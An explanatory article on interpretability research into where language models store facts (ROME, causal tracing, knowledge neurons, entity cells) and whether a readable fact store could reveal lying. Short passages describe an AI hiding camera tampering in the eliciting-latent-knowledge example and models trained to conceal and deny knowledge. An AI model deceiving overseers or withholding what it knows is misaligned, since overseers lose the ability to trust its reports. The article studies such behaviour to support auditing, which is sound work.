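# Can a language model's factual knowledge be separated and read out to show what it knows or hides?

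## What is the hope, and what would have to be true for it to work?

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to continue text, and it picks up many facts about the world in the process. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a typical model continues with "Paris". Training adjusted billions of numbers until the network predicted text well, and that fact is somewhere among those numbers, although nobody entered it by hand. Interpretability researchers try to find where a model stores such facts and in what form. This matters partly for safety, because people mostly find out what a model knows by asking it, and an answer can be wrong for reasons that the answer does not show.

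Some alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to do what people intend, have hoped for a more direct check. *Gender Vectors in ROME's Latent Space* (2023) briefly describes one at the end. It is a post by the user Xodarap on LessWrong, a forum where much informal alignment research appears. If models have a "fact storage" module separate from the rest of the network, and if people can interpret it, then "we could simply look at the fact storage module" to see whether the model is "lying" about what it knows. In the post's experiment, a simple classifier could tell which way an edit had flipped the gender a model assigned to a name. Xodarap called this a tiny step and suspected that gender was an unusually easy case.

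Here, a fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object, as in (Eiffel Tower, city, Paris). The hypothesised fact store is a part of the model that holds its facts and little else. Whether a model could contain one depends on how it gets from a prompt to an answer.

### From a prompt to "Paris"

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. In GPT-J, the six-billion-parameter model in Xodarap's experiment, each vector has about 4,000 numbers. At the start, the vector at "Tower" reflects that token alone, so it would be the same if the text were about the Tokyo Tower.

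The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 28 of them in GPT-J. Each layer has two working parts. Attention moves information between positions, so the vector at "Tower" can take in the fact that "Eiffel" came just before it. The MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") handles one position at a time: it multiplies the vector by a large matrix, passes the results through a function that damps most of them towards zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, so that, leaving out some rescaling,

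new x = x + a + m

where x is the vector at one position, a is what attention contributes and m is what the MLP layer contributes. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model takes the vector at the final token, "of", and multiplies it by one more matrix to get a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It turns the scores into probabilities, and if all has gone well "Paris" comes out on top.

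The matrices are the model's weights. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every prompt. The vectors x, a and m are activations, which the model computes anew for each text. The word "Paris" isn't in the prompt, so the link between the tower and the city must come from the weights. That link must also be present in the activations by the end, because the last matrix needs it to produce "Paris". A fact store in the sense of the LessWrong post would be part of the weights. Someone who reads the activations sees only what the model has retrieved for the current text.

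The most common tool for reading activations is the probe, a small classifier. To build one for truth, a researcher might run a model on a thousand true sentences and a thousand false ones, save the residual-stream vector x at the end of each, and fit a direction w and an offset b so that w·x + b is positive for the true sentences and negative for the false ones. If the probe also sorts new sentences correctly, the activations contain information that separates true from false, at least for sentences of that kind. This does not show that the model uses the information. *Observable Propagation* (Dunefsky and Cohan) defines a feature vector as a direction in activation space that corresponds to a concept the model uses in its computation. A probe finds candidates for such directions, but showing that the model uses them takes further experiments.

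### The problem of latent knowledge

People don't need to examine a network's internals to learn facts they can easily look up, such as where the Eiffel Tower is. The hard case is a question whose answer they cannot check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, named this problem and illustrates it with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the vault's camera will show after each, and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to human judges. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera without making the footage look wrong. Yet a model that correctly predicts the footage from a doctored camera must somewhere have taken the doctoring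 into account. The problem is to get the model to report information like this when the people asking cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one.

A model can acquire latent knowledge without any motive to hide it. In the abstract of a talk, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which Adrian Gerlach listed on the Effective Altruism Forum, Christiano gives the example of a model that predicts the next frame of a video. The model may infer the positions and speeds of objects because that helps it predict. Nobody asked it for the speeds, and it has no output for reporting them.

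The research group EleutherAI observes in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that the usual approach is some version of asking the model what it thinks. But the answer is just another output, and people can train a model's answers only on questions whose correct answers they already know. On those questions, a reporter that faithfully translates the model's information scores as well as one that predicts what a human would conclude. Most of the 2021 report is about this difficulty. A readable fact store would avoid it, because no one would have to rely on the model's own report. The problem was still open in 2026, when *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* restated it in nearly the same terms. That paper concludes from earlier studies of probes and of models' confidence in their own answers that relevant knowledge is often present before a model expresses it reliably.

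The two proposals have somewhat different goals. Christiano and colleagues consider only plain facts about the outside world, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, and explicitly set aside whether the AI is "lying". The hope in the LessWrong post extends to detecting lies, which requires an account of what counts as a lie.

### Ignorance, lying and withholding

Suppose someone asks a model which city the Eiffel Tower is in, and the model answers "Rome".

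The model may have the fact wrong, or it may have no information and be guessing. If training left the network with a link from the tower to Rome, the error should turn up elsewhere too. If asked which river runs past the tower, the model would say the Tiber. If asked to plan a day around a visit, it would schedule the Colosseum for the afternoon. The false answer comes from ignorance, so reading out the model's knowledge would reveal only the same mistake.

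Or the model may answer "Rome" and yet name the Seine and plan the visit around the Paris metro. The network then uses the right information in other tasks, but its direct answer contradicts it. "Belief" here need only mean information that steers the model's behaviour across many tasks, whatever it outputs on one of them. A false answer that contradicts the model's own belief is not always a lie. A model will also produce false sentences when it writes dialogue for a confused tourist, or when a user asks it to pretend that the tower has moved. Among people, lying also involves an intention to deceive, which the contradiction alone does not establish.

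A model can withhold a fact without stating anything false. It may decline to give the tower's location, or leave the tower off a list of Paris landmarks, even though it has the information and would use it to plan the trip. Checking each of its statements against an encyclopaedia would find no errors.

Researchers can build such cases on purpose. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to act on a piece of knowledge and to deny having it. One model writes replies that fit a female user, but denies knowing the user's gender when she asks directly. The denial alone looks just like ignorance. The pattern of the other replies reveals the knowledge, and the researchers knew to look for that pattern because they had trained the secret into the model.

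An auditor who did not plant the secret has a harder job, because when a method finds nothing, the model may still hold a secret that the method missed. One such method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a truth-like direction in activations without labelled examples. *MechELK* (2026) lists among its weaknesses that it cannot distinguish latent knowledge from knowledge the model lacks.

### Four claims

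For the plan in the LessWrong post to work, four things have to be true of a model's facts. Evidence for one can easily sound like evidence for the next, so it helps to have them apart:

- The facts are located: an identifiable part of the network supplies them, and interfering with that part changes the model's answers about them.
- They are separable: researchers can remove, switch off or inspect that part without disturbing the rest of the model.
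- They are readable: some procedure turns the contents into statements that a person can understand, including statements nobody thought to look for.
- They are indicative: what the procedure prints is what the model believes at the time it gives the answer in question.

The model that answers "Rome" can show how each of these might hold while the next one fails.

Suppose researchers find that a model can't recall which city the Eiffel Tower is in when they disrupt a few of its layers, and that it recovers when they restore them. They have then located the fact, but the same layers may also do many other things. Xodarap explained in a reply to a reader's question under the post that the weights that look up information about "Ben" also look up "the Eiffel Tower", so tampering with one will also disturb the other in ways that are hard to predict.

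Superposition is a likely reason for such sharing. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* describes it as a network representing more features than it has neurons, by giving each feature a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. Because of this overlap, removing one feature can also disturb others. For example, three features can share a two-dimensional plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. Any two of the directions then have an inner product of −0.5, so a vector that carries only the first feature, at strength 1, also gives a reading of −0.5 on each of the others. Deleting the first direction shrinks the other two by about 13% and leaves them pointing in opposite directions, so a text that has both remaining features in equal strength will register as having neither. Real networks have thousands of dimensions, and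 the overlaps can be far smaller, but there are also far more features, and small disturbances can add up.

Now suppose the tower's city and every other fact sit in a block that researchers can unplug, and the unplugged model still writes good English and does arithmetic. The store they have separated is still a few billion numbers. Xodarap made this complaint about a single vector from the editing method in the post, which presumably contains the tower's location somehow but looks like just 4,000 or so floating-point numbers. The store may also not contain a neat list of facts. In the vault report's example, people think of the diamond as being "inside the vault" or "in the robber's pack", while the model tracks what occupies each point in space. Translating is easy there, because one can check every point for the diamond and then see which human description covers it. In general, nobody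 has the translation. The Alignment Research Center says in *ARC's first technical report*, its summary of the work, that the core difficulty is learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

Suppose the translation exists too. The researchers run it on the block and it prints (Eiffel Tower, city, Paris), although the model has just answered "Rome". The model may have lied, but the printout is not enough to show that it did. The block might also contain (Eiffel Tower, city, Rome), picked up from a novel or a web page about this example, and the printout does not show which entry the model used. The model may also have produced the answer without using the block, or the user may have begun the conversation by asking it to imagine that the tower had moved. To show that the model lied, the researchers would have to show that "Paris" was active and in use while the model was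 producing "Rome", and that nothing in the context had made "Rome" the appropriate answer.

The four claims don't strictly build on one another, because a probe can work without a separate store of facts. It reads activations wherever the information happens to be, even if the network's facts are thoroughly mixed up with everything else. Much of the practical research on detecting dishonesty takes this approach. However, when a probe finds nothing, the model may be either ignorant of the fact or concealing it. If all of the model's facts were in one readable place, finding nothing about the tower there would be good evidence that the model was ignorant.

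## How does a language model store and fetch a fact?

Researchers worked out the standard account mostly between 2020 and 2023, by studying models that are small by today's standards, such as BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-J. The account starts with the MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's weights.

### The MLP layer as a memory

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, began with an observation about the arithmetic of these layers: it has almost the same form as a lookup in a memory. Written out neuron by neuron, and leaving out some constant terms, an MLP layer computes

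output = Σᵢ f(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

Here x is the vector that enters the layer at one token position, and i runs over the layer's neurons. Each neuron has a key kᵢ, a row of the layer's first matrix, and a value vᵢ, a row of the second. The dot product kᵢ · x is large when x points in the same direction as the key. The function f turns negative dot products into zero or something close to it, and the result sets how much of vᵢ the neuron adds to the output. So a neuron works like a rule of the form "if the text so far looks like this, add that". *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses this formula, with the constant terms added back.

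To find out what the entries contain, Geva and colleagues randomly picked 160 of the 65,536 MLP neurons in a 16-layer model and retrieved the 25 snippets of training text that best matched each one's key. Graduate students looked for patterns in the snippets and found at least one for every key. For example, a key in layer 6 matched military text ending in "base" or "bases", and one in layer 16 matched text about TV shows. Keys in the lower layers mostly matched particular wordings, while keys in the upper layers more often matched topics.

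An MLP layer's entries are harder to read than a list of facts. When the researchers translated each value into a ranking of possible next words, its top word matched the word that followed the snippet that most strongly activated its key at most about 3.5% of the time. That is thousands of times better than chance, but it leaves most values without an obvious reading. A layer also usually assembles what it retrieves from hundreds of entries. A typical text activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any single neuron in it.

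Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the few neurons behind each fact in BERT, an early model that fills in blanks. For a prompt like "The capital of Ireland is ___", they raised each neuron's activation in steps from zero to its normal level and added up the resulting changes in the probability of "Dublin". They kept only the neurons that scored highly across many phrasings of the same fact, since a neuron that scores highly on only one phrasing may just be responding to its grammar. This left about four neurons per fact, out of nearly 37,000. Setting these neurons' activations to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Two facts with different relations shared almost no neurons.

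This was early and influential evidence that facts are stored in specific places in a model, but it is weaker than the figure of four neurons per fact suggests. The researchers adjusted their threshold until the average fell between two and five neurons, so the small number was partly their choice. If the right answer keeps about 71% of its probability when its "knowledge neurons" are switched off, much of its support must come from elsewhere.

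### Tracing a fact to a place

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) asked more broadly where in the computation a fact enters. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching, the copying of activations from one run of a model into another. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Seattle".

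1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model can no longer tell what the subject is, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. In the restored run, they use the same noisy input but overwrite one activation, at one token position and one layer, with its saved clean value. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that activation carries information that helps produce the answer.

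Repeating the third run for every position and layer gives a map of where restoration helps. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and two places on the map stood out. One was the last token of the prompt in the top layers, where the model is about to output its answer. The other, more surprising, was the last token of the subject, where restoring a single vector in layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 of the 18.6 points. The researchers then restored only the MLP layers' contribution there, over a few neighbouring layers at a time, and recovered up to 6.6 points. The same test on attention recovered 1.6 points, though attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

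A further test by Meng and colleagues bears on whether restoring the vector at "Needle" only gives the model its subject back, leaving some later part to look up the city. They restored the clean vector but held the MLP outputs at that position in their corrupted state. Restoring the vector at lower layers now did little, while restoring it at higher layers still worked. So the MLP layers in between do something that turns a recognised name into a vector from which the model can get "Seattle". Freezing attention instead had no similar effect.

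From this, they proposed that the middle MLP layers take in the subject and add its memorised properties to the residual stream, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also guessed that any one of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well.

### Writing a fact into one matrix

Tracing points to activations, but a fact store would have to consist of weights. Meng and colleagues tested whether the weights of these layers hold the facts by trying to write a new fact into them. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), was used in the gender experiment in the LessWrong post.

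ROME treats W, the second matrix of one MLP layer, as a memory. Its input is the key k, a vector of all the layer's neuron activations at the last token of the subject, and its output is v = Wk. In the earlier formula each neuron had its own key, but here the key is a pattern across all the neurons that represents one subject.

Suppose the aim is to move the Space Needle to Paris. The researchers feed the model the name after 50 short random openings and average the neuron activations to get k. They then search for an output v that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's normal output, with a penalty if the model starts to continue "The Space Needle is a" differently. Up to this point they have changed no weights. The edit itself is one formula:

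new W = W + L (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where L = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The vector v − Wk is the difference between the output they want and the layer's current output for k. The matrix C summarises which keys the layer usually receives, and they estimate it from Wikipedia text. With the new W, the key k returns exactly v. Of all the changes to W that achieve this, the formula gives the one that changes the layer's outputs for its usual keys least, measured by total squared error.

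A layer with two neurons is small enough to check by hand. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, so that the layer returns every key unchanged, and choose k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). Then v − Wk = (−1, 1) and the denominator is 1, so L = (−1, 1) and

new W = [[1, 0], [0, 1]] + [[−1, 0], [1, 0]] = [[0, 0], [1, 1]]

The edited key (1, 0) now returns (0, 1), as intended. The key (0, 1) is at a right angle to it, so it still returns (0, 1). But another subject's key, (0.6, 0.8), used to return (0.6, 0.8) and now returns (0, 1.4), although nobody meant to edit it. Its overlap with k is 0.6, so its output changed by 0.6 times as much as the output for k.

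The matrix C is meant to limit this kind of damage, but it protects common keys partly by letting the outputs for rare keys change more. Suppose the layer receives (0.6, 0.8) nine times as often as (0.8, −0.6), the key at a right angle to it. With C calculated from those keys, the same edit moves the output for (0.6, 0.8) only to about (0.50, 0.90). The output for the rare key changes by about 1.18 times (−1, 1), compared with 0.8 times (−1, 1) under the plain edit.

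The edits were cleaner on GPT-2 XL than this might suggest. After Meng and colleagues edited the model to make Pierre Curie's field medicine, it described Curie as working with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister, and as the inventor of the first vaccine. It still gave astronomy as the physicist Robert Millikan's field, as it had before the edit, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on the same false statement changed Millikan's field too. Edits generalised best in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, roughly the location that tracing had identified. Later work found that the best place to edit often differs from the traced one.

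Yao, Zhang and colleagues later traced such edits through the network in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024). The new information mostly entered at the edited layer, and attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, then moved it to the last token. Meng and colleagues had supposed that the model handles its own facts in the same way.

### Why keys overlap

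Overlapping keys like those in the two-neuron example are a case of superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* how training can produce it. They trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

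Features interfere only when they are active together, so if that seldom happens, a little interference does less harm than losing a feature altogether. Facts about different subjects are seldom active together, since a single token rarely refers to both the Space Needle and Pierre Curie. Large models also have room for far more features than these tiny networks, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear how much of their results would carry over to real networks.

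*Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) reports that Barnfield and colleagues proved a limit for the kind of memory that ROME assumes. A d × d matrix can hold up to about p associations, where p log p is on the order of d². For large d, p is far larger than d. In the toy models of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), frequent features tended to be well represented, and most features were either almost fully represented or hardly represented at all. If facts behave the same way, those that appear least often in a model's training data are the most likely to be missing from its memory.

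An edit to one fact might also disturb facts about unrelated subjects. In a comment on the LessWrong post, Xodarap speculated that a model might use the same direction for a person's gender and a building's architect, since buildings have no gender. Editing the gender of "Ben" might then also change the model's answer to who designed the Eiffel Tower. The post didn't test this.

### Reading the edits

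In *Gender Vectors in ROME's Latent Space*, Xodarap tested whether the vectors that ROME writes can be read. The test used GPT-J and prompts of the form "Name: Brittany. Gender:", with 500 female names and 500 male names. For each name, Xodarap ran ROME to flip the gender and recorded the difference between the new v and the old one. A linear classifier trained on 70% of these differences sorted the remaining 30% into female-to-male and male-to-female edits with no errors.

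Xodarap then searched for a single vector that the classifier would label female-to-male with the highest possible confidence, and added it when editing other names. "Ani", which the classifier had not seen, changed from female to male. "David" stayed male, but became female when Xodarap subtracted the vector instead. The method failed on one name, "Sabrina", and Xodarap could not find out why.

At least one kind of content in these vectors has a simple form that people can both read and use. But the classifier read edits, each of which ROME had produced by searching for a vector that makes the model output "Male" or "Female". The edits may share a direction only because that direction raises the score of one of those two words. GPT-J may have originally stored the gender of "Brittany" quite differently. The question also had only two possible answers, which Xodarap knew in advance. Other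 concepts Xodarap tried seemed harder to interpret.

### From the subject to the answer

ROME changes what the model retrieves for a subject, but a subject has many attributes and a prompt usually requires only one. For example, a model should complete the prompt "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". The usual account of how the model gets from the subject to the requested attribute has three stages. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) summarises this account before criticising it.

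First, attention in the early layers merges the subject's name by moving information from "Beats" to the position of "Music", its last token. Then MLP layers in the early to middle part of the network load attributes of the company at that position. Because the model works from left to right, it can't use the later words "is owned by" there, so it has to load many attributes before the prompt specifies which one is needed. Finally, attention in higher layers extracts the requested attribute and moves it to the last token, "by", where the model produces its answer.

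Much of the evidence comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), in which Geva, Bastings and colleagues switched off parts of GPT-2 and GPT-J and measured what changed. They translated the vector at the subject's last token into a ranking of words to see what information about the subject the model had gathered there. For Joe Montana, the top words in GPT-J included "football", "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". Across many subjects, the share of the top 50 words that also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers at the subject's last token cut this share by about 88%, whereas switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

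They also stopped the last token from attending to the subject, a few layers at a time. In the middle-to-upper layers, this lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt had its largest effect in earlier layers, so information about the relation apparently reaches the last token before information about the subject does. In 68% of prompts, the model's final answer was already the top word in some attention layer's output at the last token. The same word ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so the attention layer wasn't simply copying it from there.

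One of their results does not fit the idea that MLP layers hold all the facts. When attention extracted the answer, the weights of an attention head alone linked the subject to the answer in 30% of cases in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) likewise concluded that recall consists of several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a simple linear map approximates the extraction well for some relations, but that earlier work had not established what sets those relations apart.

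If the model loads a subject's attributes whether or not the prompt asks for them, then finding "Apple" in the vector at "Music" does not show that the model used it. Extraction can also fail. In the false answers that Yao and colleagues examined, the attention heads that should carry the right information to the last token were either missing or carried something else. So a model can load the right fact and still output a wrong one without concealing anything.

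### Does the account hold for newer models?

Causal tracing broadly implicates early MLP layers across models, but with more exceptions than the early papers suggest. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated it on 17 models. In GPT and LLaMA models, the largest early effects came from MLP layers, as in earlier work. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model derived from Qwen, they came from attention, and the researchers concluded that these models store facts there. That conclusion may be too strong, because early attention also has to merge the tokens of the subject's name. Restoring it would therefore help recover the correct answer even if the fact itself was stored in an MLP layer.

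Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found more consistent results across larger models. The early MLP site appeared in both Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, though attention also contributed early in Qwen. The site also appeared in two diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, but recall was more spread out in those models. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced one of the same diffusion models, Dream-7B, and also found an early MLP peak at the subject, along with a very large attention effect in the lowest layers.

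Hochman and colleagues' experiment changes the account of the middle stage more. They asked how many layers a model needs to turn a name into a retrievable attribute. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they let only selected layers process Merkel's name and gave the other layers activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. They then looked for a set of layers that still produced "German" but no longer did if any layer was removed. Counting the initial word vectors as a step, these sets averaged about six steps in Llama 3.1 8B and eight in Qwen3 8B, often with gaps between the layers. In about 80% of cases they found a second set, usually deeper in the network, that also worked.

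Hochman and colleagues therefore call the view that facts sit in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading". They don't know whether models normally use the second route, or whether it only becomes visible when someone interferes with the first. Either way, a researcher who disables one set of layers and sees the answer disappear may not have removed everything the model could use to rebuild it.

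### What resisted reverse-engineering

None of these experiments explains how the weights turn a name into an attribute. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to work this out neuron by neuron in *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from Google DeepMind's interpretability team. They chose about as simple a case as they could, in which the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia matches each of 1,500 athletes to one of three sports. A typical prompt was "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of".

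The researchers found the parts of the model that look up an athlete's sport. For athletes with two-token names, the first two attention layers bring the first name to the position of the surname. Five MLP layers then process the combined name, after which a linear probe can read off the sport. Later attention heads carry the sport to the end of the prompt. When the researchers removed the rest of the lookup circuit, the five MLP layers still gave the right sport for 86% of the athletes in a filtered set.

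The team could not explain what happens inside those five layers, and gave up after six or seven months of full-time work. Their results counted against two possible explanations. The first was that individual neurons detect a combination such as "Michael" and "Jordan" and contribute the sport directly, but the neurons that contributed the sport depended on earlier neurons that had already combined the names. The second was that the first few layers scramble each name into a distinctive code that contains nothing about sport, which later layers then look up. In that case, a probe for sport should do no better than chance on the layers in between, but its accuracy rose steadily from layer to layer.

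In hindsight, they did not find this very surprising. Knowing that Tim Duncan played basketball doesn't help you work out that George Brett played baseball, so the network has to memorise each case, and there may be no neat procedure to discover. They did not claim to have shown that the mechanism can't be understood. Their 1,500 facts, all of a single type, were too few to determine how the roughly 50,000 neurons in their five layers work. Two years later, in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) still described the mechanisms of fact storage as unclear, and they built MLPs to hold given facts instead of dissecting trained ones.

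Nanda and colleagues recommended treating the early layers as a lookup table, without trying to explain how it works inside, and studying the vectors it produces, where attributes such as the sport are easy to read. This is enough to check a fact that someone already has in mind. But they conceded that without understanding the mechanism, it may be hard to verify that you have found all the facts the layers supply.

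## Is there one store, separate from the rest of the model?

A part of the network could be a fact store even if nobody understood how it works. ROME wrote new facts into a single MLP matrix, which suggested that a model might have such a store, but other findings about editing soon made this less convincing.

### Early doubts

If causal tracing shows where a model stores a fact, the layer it identifies should be the best place to edit that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). According to Hochman and colleagues' summary, researchers can edit facts successfully at specific locations, but the most effective location often differs from the one found by tracing.

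A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where a fact is stored. ROME searches for a layer output that makes the model answer "Paris". Such an output may exist at many layers, since they all write to the same residual stream, so an edit at one layer could change the answer even if the fact is stored elsewhere. Hochman and colleagues suggest a related explanation, in which retrieving an attribute takes several steps and an edit can succeed by interfering with any necessary step, whether or not the fact is stored there.

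Edits also work in only one direction. ROME stores the new fact under the key for its subject. After an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris, a prompt that begins "The Space Needle is in" produces that key and retrieves "Paris". A prompt for landmarks in Seattle doesn't contain the name, so it produces other keys, and the model may well still list the Space Needle.

Ordinary training has a similar limit, known as the reversal curse. Berglund and colleagues found that models trained on "A is B" fail to infer the reverse (cited in Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026, *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*). For example, a model trained on the sentence "Jane Smith is the composer of this opera" might be able to say what Jane Smith composed but not who composed the opera.

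A single store could behave like this too. A phone book has all its entries in one place, but it is nearly useless for finding a name from a number. Still, the reversal curse suggests that what people count as one fact can take up two entries in a model, so deleting one may leave the other in place.

### A neuron for Barack Obama

The strongest recent evidence for localisation concerns the subjects of facts. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched seven models for "entity cells", single MLP neurons that each respond to one person, place or organisation, whatever the prompt asks about it. The title alludes to the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to a person's grandmother.

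The researchers chose 200 well-known entities and wrote prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the name, and expressed it as the number of standard deviations above or below that neuron's average on 399 unrelated prompts. Each neuron then got a score for each entity:

score = (mean of its readings)² / (standard deviation of its readings)

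A neuron with readings of 9, 10 and 11 on three prompts about Trump scores about 122. A neuron with readings of 0, 10 and 20 has the same mean but scores only about 12, because its response depends on the question in the prompt. The neuron with the highest score became the candidate cell for that entity. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the candidates were in the first six of the model's 28 layers.

Yona and colleagues tested whether recall depends on these neurons by multiplying each candidate's activation by a negative number. When they multiplied the Obama neuron's activation by −3, a normalised measure of recall about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while recall about Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 candidates, suppressing the neuron substantially damaged recall about its own entity without making the model malfunction.

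They then tried the opposite, activating a neuron when the name was missing. They replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", set the vector at X to an average over many entities, and activated the missing entity's neuron, such as Obama's. They counted a success if the first token of a correct answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens. On the 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, activating the right neuron succeeded 63.3% of the time. The average vector alone succeeded 1.8% of the time, as did activating a different entity's neuron. Using several neurons instead of one helped with only one more entity, bringing the total to 42 of 79.

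This is a striking result for one neuron out of roughly 530,000, but the experiments favored the hypothesis in two ways. First, the researchers chose the activation strength separately for each entity, from a range that went up to 200 times the neuron's normal departure from the average, and reported the best result, which they acknowledge may be optimistic. Second, the suppression test set the neuron to −3, which makes it write the opposite of its usual output at three times the usual strength. That could cancel information about Obama that other neurons supply, so the test does not show that the model would lose its information about Obama if the neuron were only switched off.

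The effects were also weaker in the other six models. Candidate neurons appeared in their early layers too, and the version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to follow instructions had nearly the same ones as the original. But outside the Qwen family, suppressing or activating the candidates had much less consistent effects. All the entities were well known, so the results don't show whether a model has such a neuron for an obscure village or a minor politician.

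Different entities can also share a cell. In Yona and colleagues' map for Qwen2.5-7B, Japan shares a neuron with the Empire of Japan, Madrid with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy with Helen of Troy. In each pair the longer name ends with the shorter one, so these neurons may respond partly to the last word. But the neurons aren't tied to a single spelling, since the search found the same Obama neuron for most misspellings of the name and the same Paris neuron for the city's name in several languages.

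### Does such a cell hold facts, or only open access to them?

In principle, the fixed vector that the Obama neuron adds to the residual stream could contain Obama's spouse, party and birthplace in overlapping directions. It could also be an identifier that later layers use to look up those facts.

The evidence suggests that the cells act as identifiers. They are in the first few layers, and in the usual account of recall, MLP layers keep adding a subject's attributes well after that. Yona and colleagues describe the cells as anchors that "gate access to distributed factual circuits". In a small case study, they also tried to make the model name a different spouse for Obama while preserving other facts, such as his party and birthplace. To do this, they searched for a whole vector to add at the cell's layer. Scaling the neuron itself would not have been selective enough, because it affects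 the model's access to everything about Obama at once.

This also fits the evidence from Nanda and colleagues against neurons that both recognise an athlete's full name and directly supply the sport, because an entity cell only has to recognise the name.

However, models do not always seem to form an explicit identity for a subject when they recall a fact about it. Hochman and colleagues took the vectors that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B compute at a subject's name and inserted them into a new prompt designed to make the model write out who the subject was. Along the main route to an attribute, they recovered the full name in only 12.9% of cases in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen. Either the models often retrieve an attribute without first identifying the subject, or this test misses the way they represent the subject's identity.

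An identifier is much less useful to an auditor than a store. The Obama neuron could show that the model has recognised Obama in a text, but not what the model has learned about him. Suppressing the neuron stops the model from retrieving those facts from his name, but another prompt, such as a question about the 44th president, may still retrieve them.

### Several routes through the layers

Hochman and colleagues found that a model can usually get from "Angela Merkel" to "German" through more than one set of layers, or path. They began their search for these paths where the name has just entered the network. Their search method affects how much the results can show about storage.

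1. They look for the point at which the model has done enough work on the name. To do this, they take Merkel's vector after some layer and give every higher layer that same vector at her name. The earliest layer after which the model still answers "German" marks the end of the search.
2. They start again from Merkel's initial word vector and try to skip as many layers as possible. The skipped layers receive activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates, so if the model answers "English", they have skipped too much. In the researchers' illustration, jumping straight to layer 5 fails and jumping to layer 4 works.
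3. They repeat the second step from the layer they have reached, until the model needs no further work on the name.

To find a backup path, they run the search again without the end point from the first step, so the search can use deeper layers. They run the whole procedure on 2,000 prompts in each model. In the table, a path's final vector is the vector at the subject's name when the path ends, and the initial word vector counts as a step.

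| | Llama 3.1 8B, main path | Llama 3.1 8B, backup path | Qwen3 8B, main path | Qwen3 8B, backup path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of steps | 5.9 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 10.5 |
| Average last layer, counting from 0 | 4.6 | 13.9 | 8.0 | 18.1 |
| Wrong answers when another subject's activations replace the final vector | 99.5% | 95.0% | 99.4% | 94.4% |
| Wrong answers when the final vector is kept but earlier layers get another subject's activations | 44.5% | 76.6% | 56.1% | 76.9% |

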